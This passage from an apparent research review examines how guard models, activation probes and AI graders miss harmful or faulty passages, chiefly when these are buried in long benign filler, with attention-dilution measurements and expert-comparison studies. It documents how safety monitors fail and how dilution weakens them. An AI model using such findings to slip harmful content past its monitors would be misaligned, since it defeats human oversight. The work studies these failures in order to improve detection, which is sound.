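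Domhan and Zhu then showed the model the same full source and translation, but asked it to mark errors in only one sentence at a time. DeepSeek-V3 now marked roughly 148,000 spans when shown single documents and 142,000 when shown groups of five, with ranking accuracy of 85.0 and 86.6 percent respectively. The model could evidently handle the longer text, but it had trouble when a single reply had to cover all the errors in it.

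The relative effects of length and dilution may differ again in other tasks. *The First Drop of Ink*, a study of models that reason over many documents, varied the share of misleading documents while keeping the total length fixed. Filtering out documents helped mainly by shortening the text, and removing the misleading ones substantially restored performance only when almost none were left. A grader's task is different, because it has to find the unusual sentence rather than ignore it.

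### Filler, position and more natural documents

A harmful request inside an encyclopedia article is an odd text, and that could itself affect a guard model. Chen, Wu and Hu therefore repeated the test on six guard models with three kinds of filler other than English encyclopedia articles. Average recall also fell between the shortest and longest texts with these fillers, from 69 to 27 percent with real chatbot conversations, from 84 to 49 percent with computer code, and from 72 to 39 percent with Chinese Wikipedia.

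They also compared random Wikipedia passages with passages on topics close to that of the hidden passage. Guard models' average recall was about 2 to 4 points higher with the related filler. But even the related passages came from articles that had nothing to do with the harmful prompt or response. In the warfarin answer, by contrast, the nine sound sentences have the same speaker, subject and purpose as the dangerous one, and they make it look more trustworthy.

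The Wikipedia filler was also unusual because Chen, Wu and Hu discarded any passage that even one of their filtering models labeled "unsafe". This kept hidden harms out of the filler, but it also left text that is especially easy for guard models to classify as safe. Harmless sentences in a real answer about drugs or weapons would give a weaker signal of safety, and a guard model might judge a harmful passage among them differently.

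The position of the harmful passage mattered too. For prompts of 16,384 words, recall was 31 points higher when the passage was at the beginning or end than in between, compared with 7 points higher at 256 words. For responses, recall was highest at every length when the passage came first. Ghorbanpour and Fraser likewise found that models usually did best on harmful sentences in the first third of a list and worst on those in the last third. A test that always puts the harm at the beginning will therefore overstate how well a grader does.

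In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in real documents instead of using filler. They used 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, with about four errors in each. Some errors were as simple as an impossible date, while others could be found only by comparing distant passages, such as a growth rate in the text that differed from the one in a table. To get credit, a model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the right type of error.

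GPT-4o did best of the nine general-purpose models and model settings in the main comparison, with an F1 of 0.48, while human checkers scored 0.64. GPT-4o found more of the errors that require only general knowledge, with a recall of 79 percent against the humans' 61 percent, but it also raised many more false alarms, with a precision of 39 percent against their 83 percent.

Models performed much worse on the longest kinds of document. The best F1 of any model was 0.60 on industry research reports, which are short, and 0.10 on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. Prospectuses also differ from research reports in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause. Regulatory documents were an exception, with a best F1 of 0.50. He and colleagues think the models were probably trained on similar regulations. If so, a model that has learned what a document should contain may be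 less hindered by its length.

### Ordinary answers and larger models

Most chatbot answers are far shorter than 32,000 words, so the shorter texts in the guard-model test are more relevant to them. Average recall fell by a modest 12 points between 256 and 1,024 words, but the models differed widely. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66 to 38 percent, while Qwen3Guard in its strict setting lost only 3 points. The longer texts are relevant to graders that check long reports, or the thousands of words that some models write while they reason.

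The hidden passages were also often longer than a single sentence. Across the test sets that Chen, Wu and Hu drew on, average length ranged from 8 to 182 words for prompts and from 60 to 272 for responses. The double-dose instruction, at 13 words, is shorter than most of these, but it makes up 13 percent of its answer. Most of the hidden passages made up a far smaller share of the longer texts. If a grader missed the instruction in a ten-sentence answer, a lack of medical knowledge or reliance on a misleading cue, such as the referral to the clinic, would be a more likely explanation than dilution.

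Larger models also have trouble locating problems in long records. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,423 records of AI agents at work. Each record lists the agent's reasoning, actions and observations at every step of a task. Human annotators had marked the first mistake in each failed run, and the models had to determine whether a run contained a mistake and, if so, locate the first one. The mistakes arose naturally, so the study does not test planted harms.

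No model found the exact step in more than a third of the failed software or computer-use runs. The results for GPT-5.5, combined with the numbers of failed and correct runs, give the following picture:

| Type of task | Average steps | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs wrongly flagged | First mistake located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 10 | 79% | 11% | 63% |
| Software | 28 | 82% | 55% | 22% |
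| Computer use | 33 | 98% | 80% | 32% |

In the computer-use results, GPT-5.5 mostly failed both to tell failed runs from correct ones and to find the first mistake. It flagged 98 percent of failed runs, but it also flagged 80 percent of correct runs. Its F1 for verdicts was 0.87, and a grader that flagged every run would have scored 0.86, because three-quarters of the runs in that set had failed. It located the first mistake in 32 percent of the failed runs.

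GPT-5.5 was much better at judging the science runs and at finding where they went wrong. It correctly flagged 30 of the 38 failed runs and named the exact step of the first mistake in 24 of those 30. Finding that step was easier because the runs were short. A random guess is right about one time in 10 in a run of 10 steps, compared with one time in 33 in a run of 33. On computer use, accepting answers within three steps of the first mistake raised GPT-5.5's score from 32 to 54 percent, so it was often close without finding the exact step. Someone checking the run would then have only a few steps to read, but an automatic tool that rewound the agent to the step GPT-5.5 named could leave the mistake in place.

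## Measurements of attention inside grading models

Attention is how a language model combines information from different parts of a text. The total amount of attention is fixed, so harmless text can reduce the share that goes to a harmful passage. Researchers have measured this reduction inside guard models and shown experimentally that it causes some of the misses in very long texts. It is a much less likely cause of misses in ordinary answers.

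### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and updates that vector in one layer after another. Every layer contains several attention heads. To update a token, a head compares it with the tokens that came before and gives each of them a score. The softmax function then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

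The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. The head's output is a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

If three tokens score 3, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Adding 100 more tokens that score 0 lowers the first token's weight to 0.16, although its score has not changed.

In many guard models, the verdict depends on the last token of the input, because only that token can draw on the whole text. A harmful passage can affect the verdict directly, through the attention weights at the last token, or indirectly, through tokens in between that already contain information from the passage.

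### Why attention spreads out

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that in a standard model the largest weight any token can hold must shrink toward zero as the text grows. Suppose every score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, however long the text is. The top of the softmax fraction is then at most exp(M). The bottom is a sum of n terms, each at least exp(m). Therefore

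weight of any token ≤ exp(M) / (n × exp(m)) = exp(M − m) / n

Doubling the length of the text halves this ceiling.

The proof also has to show that the scores stay within fixed limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the vectors that enter its first layer come from a finite set. An attention head produces a weighted average, which can't fall outside the range of the vectors it averages. The other steps in a layer are continuous functions, which turn these bounded inputs into bounded outputs. The same limits therefore hold whether a text has 100 tokens or 100 million.

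The theorem guarantees that attention will spread out eventually, but how long the text must be before this matters depends on M − m, the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter version, M − m averaged 5.7 across heads, so a typical head could give a single token at most about 7 percent of its attention. The largest value was 14.8, and for that head the formula sets no real limit until the text exceeds 2.6 million tokens.

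A passage can quickly lose attention even when its scores stay the same. Suppose a harmful passage has 30 tokens, each scoring 3 higher than every token outside the passage. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, each harmful token counts as much as 20.1 others, and the whole passage counts as much as 603. If there are 300 other tokens, the passage gets 603 / (603 + 300), or 67 percent, of the attention.

| Other tokens | Harmful share of the text | Harmful share of attention |
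|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 86% |
| 300 | 9% | 67% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

To hold 67 percent among 30,000 tokens, the harmful tokens would have to score 7.6 above the rest instead of 3.

A model can still use information that has lost attention, since later layers can amplify a weak signal. To see how performance changes with set size, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest number in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The sets used in training had at most 16 numbers. The network was right 98.6 percent of the time on sets of 16, 81 percent on sets of 256, 54 percent on sets of 1,024, and 12 percent on sets of 16,384, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

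But the task also gets harder as the sets grow. The numbers were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the gap between the largest and second largest averages about 0.06 in a set of 16 and 0.00006 in a set of 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only from 54 to 58 percent, so near-ties may account for much of the decline.

The theorem also does not apply to some newer designs. For example, *DashAttention* proves that a softmax over only the highest-scoring tokens does not spread out in this way, because a fixed number of tokens share the attention.

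### From attention to verdict in six guard models

Chen, Wu and Hu, who tested guard models by hiding harmful passages in Wikipedia text, also measured attention in six of those models. They took the attention weights at the last token of the input, averaged them over all heads and layers, and separately summed the weights on the harmful passage, the filler and the model's instructions.

As the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1, depending on the model, while the filler's share rose. The passage's share of the words fell much more, by a factor of 128. In the worked example, making the text about 90 times longer cuts the passage's attention by a factor of 34. The guard models therefore kept much more of their attention on the harmful passage than a fixed gap in scores would predict. Passages at the end of the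 text may have contributed to this, because some heads mostly attend to nearby tokens.

The next measurement was the margin, which is the raw score a model gives the word "unsafe" minus the score it gives "safe" before it writes its verdict. A positive margin produces the verdict "unsafe". In all six models, the average margin on harmful texts shrank as the filler got longer. For many texts, the margin dropped below zero, which flipped the verdict to "safe".

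Texts made only of copies of the harmful passage showed no such general drop in margin, and attention to harmful words was higher at the greatest length than at the shortest. The attention result is nearly guaranteed, because these texts contain no filler to take attention away. Guard models on average still missed more of these texts as they grew longer, so long texts can cause misses even when harmful words receive plenty of attention.

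Attention, margin and recall all fall with length, so they would be correlated even if none of them affected the others. Chen, Wu and Hu therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together after removing the effect of a third, here the logarithm of the length. They used 48 data points, one for each of six models at each of eight lengths.

| | Correlation | After removing the effect of length |
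|---|---|---|
| Attention and margin | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Margin and recall | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Attention and recall | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The link between margin and recall is expected, because the margin determines the verdict. The link between attention and recall is more informative but weaker. The correlation of 0.56 means that attention accounts for about 31 percent (0.56 squared) of the variation in recall that remains after removing the effect of length. The 48 points also come from only six models. If one model happens to attend more to harmful passages and also flags more texts for an unrelated reason, all eight of its points will support the correlation. Chen, Wu and Hu describe the result as consistent with a causal chain rather than proof of one.

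### Changing what the models attend to

Interventions are better evidence because researchers change a model's attention and observe the effect on its verdict. Chen, Wu and Hu ran two on harmful texts of 8,192 to 32,768 words.

In the first test, they hid all the filler from the model's attention and left only the harmful passage and the instructions visible. Recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they instead hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, recall fell to 24.0 percent. Shortening the visible text therefore improved recall only when the harmful passage stayed visible.

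The 24.0 percent consists of "unsafe" verdicts on texts whose harmful passage the model could not see. The six models also wrongly flagged about 16 percent of harmless texts at 32,768 words. Some of the correct verdicts on full texts were probably also unrelated to the harmful passage.

Hiding text this way may itself lower performance. The visible words keep their original positions, which leaves long gaps of a kind the model never saw in training. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models lost at least 7.9 percent of their performance when 30,000 hidden tokens separated the evidence from the question, and attributed the loss to length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared hidden and visible filler on a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens. Accuracy was between 96 and 99 percent with neutral filler visible, but between 48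 and 54 percent with the same filler hidden. If guard models react similarly, 70.2 percent understates the share they would catch if given the harmful passage alone. The same six models caught about 79 percent at 256 words.

In the second intervention, Chen, Wu and Hu changed only a few heads. Attention to harmful passages was concentrated, with the top 5 percent of heads accounting for between 28 and 52 percent of the total. They then selected the 5 percent of heads in each model that most consistently favored the harmful passage over the filler at every length, which is about 51 heads in a model with 1,024, such as Llama Guard 3. They multiplied these heads' weights on the harmful passage by 2, 4 or 8, then rescaled all the weights so that they still summed to 1. For example, multiplying by 8 would raise a passage's share of a head's attention from 2 percent to 14 percent.

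Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These heads help the models detect harm, but amplifying them recovered less than a third of the recall that hiding the filler did. One reason may be that the change affected attention only at the last token, while other heads, and tokens in the middle of the text, also pass on information about the harm. The filler may also affect the verdict by adding evidence of safety as well as by taking attention away.

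Chen, Wu and Hu gave the same texts to the general-purpose models from which developers had built the guard models, and found that largely the same heads already attended to the harmful passages. Safety training had strengthened these heads. At 32,768 words, the guard models' top heads gave the harmful passage 1.8 to 5.3 times as much attention as the original models' top heads did.

Other kinds of graders may also depend on a few heads. *Beyond Scores* (2026) tested two models that rate summaries. In one of them, Themis, the rating depended on a narrow band of heads in layers 10 and 11 of 32, and individual heads elsewhere had negligible effects. The other model used the same band, and then attention in a wider range of later layers.

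All six guard models in the attention study give their verdict directly. The study does not include GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, so its measurements cannot explain why that model lost so much less recall than the rest.

### Averages and maximums in activation probes

Some detectors use a model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token, instead of its written verdict. A small classifier called a probe scores each token, and a pooling rule combines these scores into one for the whole text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the main options. A mean probe averages the token scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average, using learned weights normalized by a softmax. Other probes take the maximum over single tokens or short windows.

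Averaging token scores can make a probe miss a single harmful token. Suppose a probe flags a text as harmful when its pooled score is above 0, and one harmful token scores 8 while each harmless token scores −0.5. With 9 harmless tokens, the average is 0.35 and the probe flags the text. With 99 harmless tokens, the average is −0.42 and the text passes. The maximum score is 8 in both cases, so a probe that used the maximum instead of the average would flag both texts.

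Like checking every sentence separately, using the maximum makes false alarms more likely as the text grows. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance of triggering a false alarm.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts. For the long tests, they placed harmful requests before, after or between large collections of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

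| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to a maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
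| Attention probe, weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt as a grader | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probes in the first two rows were both trained with an average and differed only in how they pooled scores at test time. Replacing the average with a maximum cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1 to 1.7 percent, but raised false alarms on long harmless prompts from 0.5 to 13.6 percent. Switching the attention probe from a weighted average to a maximum raised false alarms even more. Taking the maximum over ten-token windows avoided most of these false alarms, because several neighboring tokens must score high together.

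The dispersion theorem's bound applies to the attention probe trained on long prompts, because that probe still takes a softmax-weighted average. Yet it missed only 1.3 percent of long attacks, compared with 87.9 percent for the version trained on short prompts, so the bound alone does not make a probe fail on long prompts. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for pooling rules that a probe could learn from short prompts alone.

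These probes judged users' prompts, not a model's answers. Taking the maximum also gave no advantage when training and test texts were similar. On 12 public datasets on topics such as ethics and news, the attention probe with its usual weighted average had a median AUROC about half a point higher than versions that took a maximum.

Fujikawa and Sato compared the two pooling rules in a detector for hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. The detector computes 256 features for each token in an AI answer, then takes either the average or the maximum of each feature over the answer. The maximum did better in all twelve combinations of four question sets and three models, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUROC, depending on the model.

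The answers in those tests averaged only 6 to 35 tokens. If the maximum helps mainly by preventing dilution, its advantage should be larger in long answers. Fujikawa and Sato also tested answers of about 740 tokens, from two models. The maximum reached 0.783 and the average 0.759 for the smaller model, while both reached 0.739 for the larger one.

The labels may explain why the maximum's advantage did not grow consistently. A long answer counted as hallucinated only if at least 10 percent of the names and other specific items that the researchers checked were unsupported, so an answer with one false item among 50 would count as sound. An average suits a label that depends on a proportion. A maximum should help most when a single bad sentence makes the whole answer harmful, but no test in the study used such labels on long answers.

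The maximum also did worse than the average in nine of the twelve short-answer tests when Fujikawa and Sato pooled the model's raw activations before computing any features. Taking the maximum of each activation dimension separately combines values from different tokens, which can destroy patterns that exist only within one token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) likewise found no single best pooling rule. The maximum did best on two of its three text-classification tasks, and the last token's activation did best on the third.

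### Dilution and competition at a million tokens

Harmless text can weaken a signal through its quantity, or because some of it resembles the target closely enough to compete with it. A study of document retrieval allows a comparison of the two. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to read a collection of documents and a question, then give the code of the document that best answers the question. Training used 256 documents at a time, while the tests used up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

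They compared it with a conventional search model of the same size. That model turns each document into a vector separately, so adding documents can't dilute the attention given to any one of them.

| Documents | Language model correct | Conventional search correct | Right document's share of the attention output | At least one head ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 95.5% | 91% | 98% |
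| 2,500 | 43.8% | 52.8% | 19% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 38.5% | 6% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 1% | 8% |

The last two columns describe layer 19, where the model's answer begins to settle. The size of that layer's output fell by only 36 percent, but almost all of it now came from the wrong documents. Accuracy in picking out the right document fell more slowly for individual heads than for the layer's output. The per-head figure is generous, though, because it counts a success if any one of 16 heads is right, and the model has no label for which head that is.

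Conventional search also fell from 95.5 to 20.2 percent, without any dilution of attention. Many of the added documents were chosen to resemble right answers, so they probably account for most of the decline in both systems. Dilution better explains the remaining gap between the two systems, 20.2 percent versus 0.2 percent at 10,000 documents.

Changes to the attention mechanism support this reading. When Gollapudi and colleagues multiplied the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, the model got about 17 percent right at 10,000 documents. When they instead limited the later layers to the 256 most promising documents, it got 18.8 percent right. Both changes removed most of the gap, but neither did better than conventional search on this test.

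The first change raised the right document's share of attention in layer 19 from 0.2 percent to only 1.9 percent, so a small share can be enough for a correct answer. The score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, fell from 95.0 to 16.2 percent on the same test. Conventional search declined by a similar amount, so there is little reason to suspect that dilution did additional harm.

Retrieval is easier than grading in one respect, because the question describes what to look for. A guard model has to notice any kind of harm without knowing in advance what it will be about. This difference may be why neutral filler did not hurt retrieval at 32,000 tokens in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, while guard models lost much of their recall with the Wikipedia filler.

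### Attention in ordinary answers

In an answer of ordinary length, dispersion has little effect unless the tokens in the harmful sentence score only slightly higher than the rest. Suppose the warfarin answer has 130 tokens, 17 of them in the instruction to take a double dose. If those 17 tokens score 3 higher than the others, they hold 75 percent of a head's attention. In an answer of 1,300 tokens, they would still hold 21 percent, which is more than the right document needed in the retrieval study. If score ranges in Gemma are as wide in short texts as they were in the code file, a typical head could also give a single token up to 70 percent of its attention in a text of 130 tokens.

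Narrowing the gap in scores reduces the double-dose instruction's share of attention more than moderately lengthening the answer does. If the instruction scores only 1 above the other sentences, it gets 29 percent of the attention in the 130-token answer. If it scores the same as the others, it gets 13 percent, which is its share of the text. Scores could easily be this close in a grader that hasn't learned that the instruction is dangerous, because every sentence in the answer is about the same drug. The low attention would then result from the missing knowledge, and amplifying the attention would not supply the correct dose.

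Tests on clinical notes also suggest that models often find the right sentence in a short text but misjudge it. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) evaluated 15 models on pairs of notes, one with an error and one without. In one test set, the notes averaged about eight sentences. When models called both notes in a pair from this set erroneous, the evidence they cited from the faulty note included the sentence with the error in 70 percent of cases on average.

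## Comparisons with passages that human experts marked

Experts can mark the harmful or faulty passages in ordinary answers, and researchers can then check which of those passages a grader also finds. In the largest such comparisons, most graders found fewer than half of the marked passages. But experts often disagree about which passages to mark, so some of these misses may be differences of opinion.

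### Mental health professionals and nine graders

For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply. Each question had four answers of at most 250 words, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist. The researchers recruited 100 mental health professionals, and five of them rated each answer without knowing its source, for a total of 2,000 evaluations. The raters scored qualities such as empathy, factual accuracy and toxicity, which covers stigmatizing and dismissive language as well as abuse. They also recorded whether the answer gave medical advice that only a licensed professional should give. For medical advice, factual errors and toxicity, they copied out the passages behind their ratings.

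Nine models then graded the same answers, and most gave higher scores than the experts did. They often gave AI-written answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual accuracy. All nine gave the lowest possible toxicity scores, while the experts' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 1.4 for Llama 3.3's answers to 2.6 for the human therapists' answers.

Li and colleagues also report that the graders ranked the models differently from the experts, since every grader preferred Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-4. This is weak evidence against the graders, because the experts scored GPT-4 at 3.28 and Gemini at 3.26 for overall quality, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72).

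The test of localization used separate prompts, which asked each grader to copy out any sentences that were medical advice, incorrect or toxic. The researchers compared the results with the sentences that at least two of the five experts had flagged. They report percentages for each source of answers. Converted into counts and added up, the results are as follows:

| Grader | Medical advice found (of 61) | Factual errors found (of 102) | Toxic sentences found (of 111) |
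|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 7 (7%) | 3 (3%) |
| GPT-4 | 11 (18%) | 4 (4%) | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8 (13%) | 37 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 14 (23%) | 6 (6%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 17 (28%) | 9 (9%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 (10%) | 5 (5%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 (16%) | 7 (7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 (15%) | 46 (45%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 (21%) | 5 (5%) | 0 |

The nine graders had 999 chances in total to identify a toxic sentence and did so 4 times. This may be partly because the prompt called for text "that you think is toxic" without defining the term, so a model could identify a reply as dismissive and still not copy it out as toxic.

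The prompt for factual errors was less ambiguous, but only two graders found more than a tenth of the errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 46 errors in the therapists' answers but none of the 27 in AI-written answers. GPT-5 found 8 of those 27. These figures measure only recall, and the study does not report how many other sentences each grader copied.

A second experiment gave the graders more help. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific failures, such as recommending a particular medication or speculating about symptoms. Nine models answered each question, and a professional recorded whether each answer showed the targeted failure. Eight graders then made the same judgment, using a description of the failure and an example that included experts' comments.

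The best F1 was 0.50, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 26 percent of the answers contained the failure, averaged over models and types of failure, so a grader that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 0.42. One that always answered "no" would have been right about 74 percent of the time, which was also the highest accuracy of any grader. Five professionals split the 1,080 answers, so each answer had only one expert's label, and some disagreements may be the expert's mistake.

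### Errors that native speakers notice

*JuICE* (2026) is a collection of cultural and linguistic errors in AI answers. Many of the errors are harmless. For example, one story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. The collection is still useful here because it is large and tests recent graders on single sentences. It contains 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of practical advice written for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Forty-four native speakers helped identify 7,470 erroneous spans in 33,621 sentences.

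In the sentence test, a grader received the question, the full answer and one target sentence, and had to decide whether that sentence contained an error. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
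| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Always "no error" | 0.82 | none | 0 | 0 |

The first four graders have almost the same accuracy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than twice as many errors as Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy barely reflects this difference because only about 18 percent of sentences contain an error. When Claude Opus 4.7 flagged a sentence, it was right 77 percent of the time, but it flagged only about 6 percent of sentences.

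Unlike the models in the translation study, these graders did not have to search for the error or fit a long list of errors into one reply. Claude Opus 4.7 graded each faulty sentence separately, with the whole answer for context, and still passed three-quarters of them. It may have failed to detect the errors, or it may have flagged sentences only when it had high confidence that they were wrong. Its high precision suggests that a lower threshold for flagging would catch some of the missed errors.

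Some kinds of error were much harder to detect than others. Among the six best graders, recall ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 on plain mistakes in language and from 0.25 to 0.60 on false statements about a culture. It was only 0.10 to 0.31 on omissions of cultural context that a local reader would consider essential. Omissions are difficult to localize because there are no wrong words to mark.

Other errors were true statements in the wrong place. One answer correctly defined *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but put it in a description of funerals, as if it were specifically about mourning the dead. When the researchers checked claims like this one against Google Search results, a claim passed in 2,122 sentences where native speakers had marked an error. A grader that only checks for false statements would miss such errors. Similarly, advice that is accurate in general can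 still harm the person who asked for it.

### Same verdict, different reasons

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also examines omissions. It tests whether graders can tell when a medical answer is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something a patient needs to make a safe decision. Three models graded answers from two collections, using rubrics that ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist written for each question. When a grader and the clinicians both called an answer incomplete, the researchers compared the grader's reasons with the clinicians' reasons.

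In 24.6 percent of these pairs, the grader identified the same core omission as the clinician. The reasons partly overlapped in 45.2 percent and were entirely different in 30.2 percent. One question came from a pregnant woman who lifted weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could drop on her abdomen. The grader flagged that the answer left out the warning signs for stopping exercise and the conditions, such as preeclampsia, that make weightlifting risky in pregnancy. A developer who used the grader's comments to revise the answer would still leave out the advice about falling weights.

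The comparison was lenient in giving a grader that listed ten omissions full credit if one of them covered the clinician's concern. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three graders, also decided whether the reasons matched. In HealthBench, one of the two collections, the "clinician" verdict also came partly from a model, because GPT-4.1 had checked the answers against the physicians' criteria.

The graders in this study were also poor at the overall verdict. Their AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, excluding one comparison that was circular by design. In HealthBench, 77 percent of the answers counted as incomplete, so a grader that flagged answers at random would often have agreed with the clinicians, but rarely for the same reason. The study therefore doesn't show how often a grader with reliable verdicts would cite the wrong reason.

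### Framing and trigger words

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, examines why graders make mistakes. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts, which GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered with content filters switched off. Annotators then labeled every prompt and response for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a four-level scale from safe to high severity. Each response received one label per category, for a total of 5,000. The labels cover whole responses, so the study tests graders' overall verdicts rather than their ability to locate harmful passages.

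GPT-5, working from Microsoft's published definitions, chose the same level as the annotators in 93.4 percent of these decisions. Treating every level above "safe" as harmful gives this picture:

| | Harmful according to annotators | Safe according to annotators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 | 70 | 233 | 303 |
| Passed by GPT-5 | 76 | 4,621 | 4,697 |
| Total | 146 | 4,854 | 5,000 |

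Its recall was 0.48 and its precision 0.23. A grader that always answered "safe" would have been right 97.1 percent of the time.

GPT-5 did much better on the prompts than on the responses, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82. Length could be part of the reason, since the prompts had a median length of 21 tokens and the responses 221. The prompts were also more blatant. The annotators had written them to cover every level of severity, and 344 of the 1,250 were at the highest level, compared with 7 of the responses.

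Hu and colleagues examined all 329 of GPT-5's errors on responses, including 20 where it recognized the harm but chose the wrong severity. Two language models assigned each error one main cause from a fixed list, and a third model settled their disagreements.

| Main cause | Errors | Harm missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational, historical, fictional or similar framing | 155 | 63 | 89 |
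| Trigger words in safe text | 143 | 0 | 143 |
| Harmful span lost in a longer safe response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All other causes | 31 | 13 | 1 |

Framing accounted for 63 of the 76 misses. Such cases can be debatable. In one of the study's examples, the prompt described the thumbscrew as a torture instrument from early modern Europe, and the response explained how it crushed fingers and broke bones. The annotators labeled the response as violence of medium severity, but a reader could also take it as ordinary history.

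This is evidence against the claim that graders miss harm mainly because harmless text surrounds it, and it fits the earlier calculation that dilution matters little in answers of a few hundred tokens. However, length may still have contributed. The errors tended to occur in longer responses, and the two models that coded them could assign each error only one main cause. They coded framing as the cause because it was the more specific explanation. They also disagreed on 19 percent of the errors.

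### Graders that were stricter than people

A grader can miss harms without being lenient overall. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5 missed half of the harmful labels but flagged twice as many cases as the annotators did. It flagged violence more often than they did (139 times to 33) and sexual content less often (47 to 58).

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether medical AI systems give a definite diagnosis or treatment when they don't have enough information. A small grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, was far stricter than physicians. In one sample of 120 answers, it rated 44 percent unsafe, while the majority of three physicians rated 6.7 percent unsafe.

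A second grader, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, was much more lenient. Both graders scored 3,534 answers. GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 of them as unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 5 alone flagged 15. Physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, and they agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 in all 46 cases they could judge.

GPT-5.4-nano's strictness did come with high recall. Afrasyab assembled another set of answers more likely to be unsafe, without using either grader's labels to choose them. The physicians could judge 66 of these and called 6 unsafe, and GPT-5.4-nano flagged all 6. It also flagged about 45 percent of the safe answers, so only about one flag in five was correct. With only six unsafe answers, the recall estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 61 to 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 5, the more lenient grader, had scored only one of the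 six, so the set can't show whether it would have missed more.

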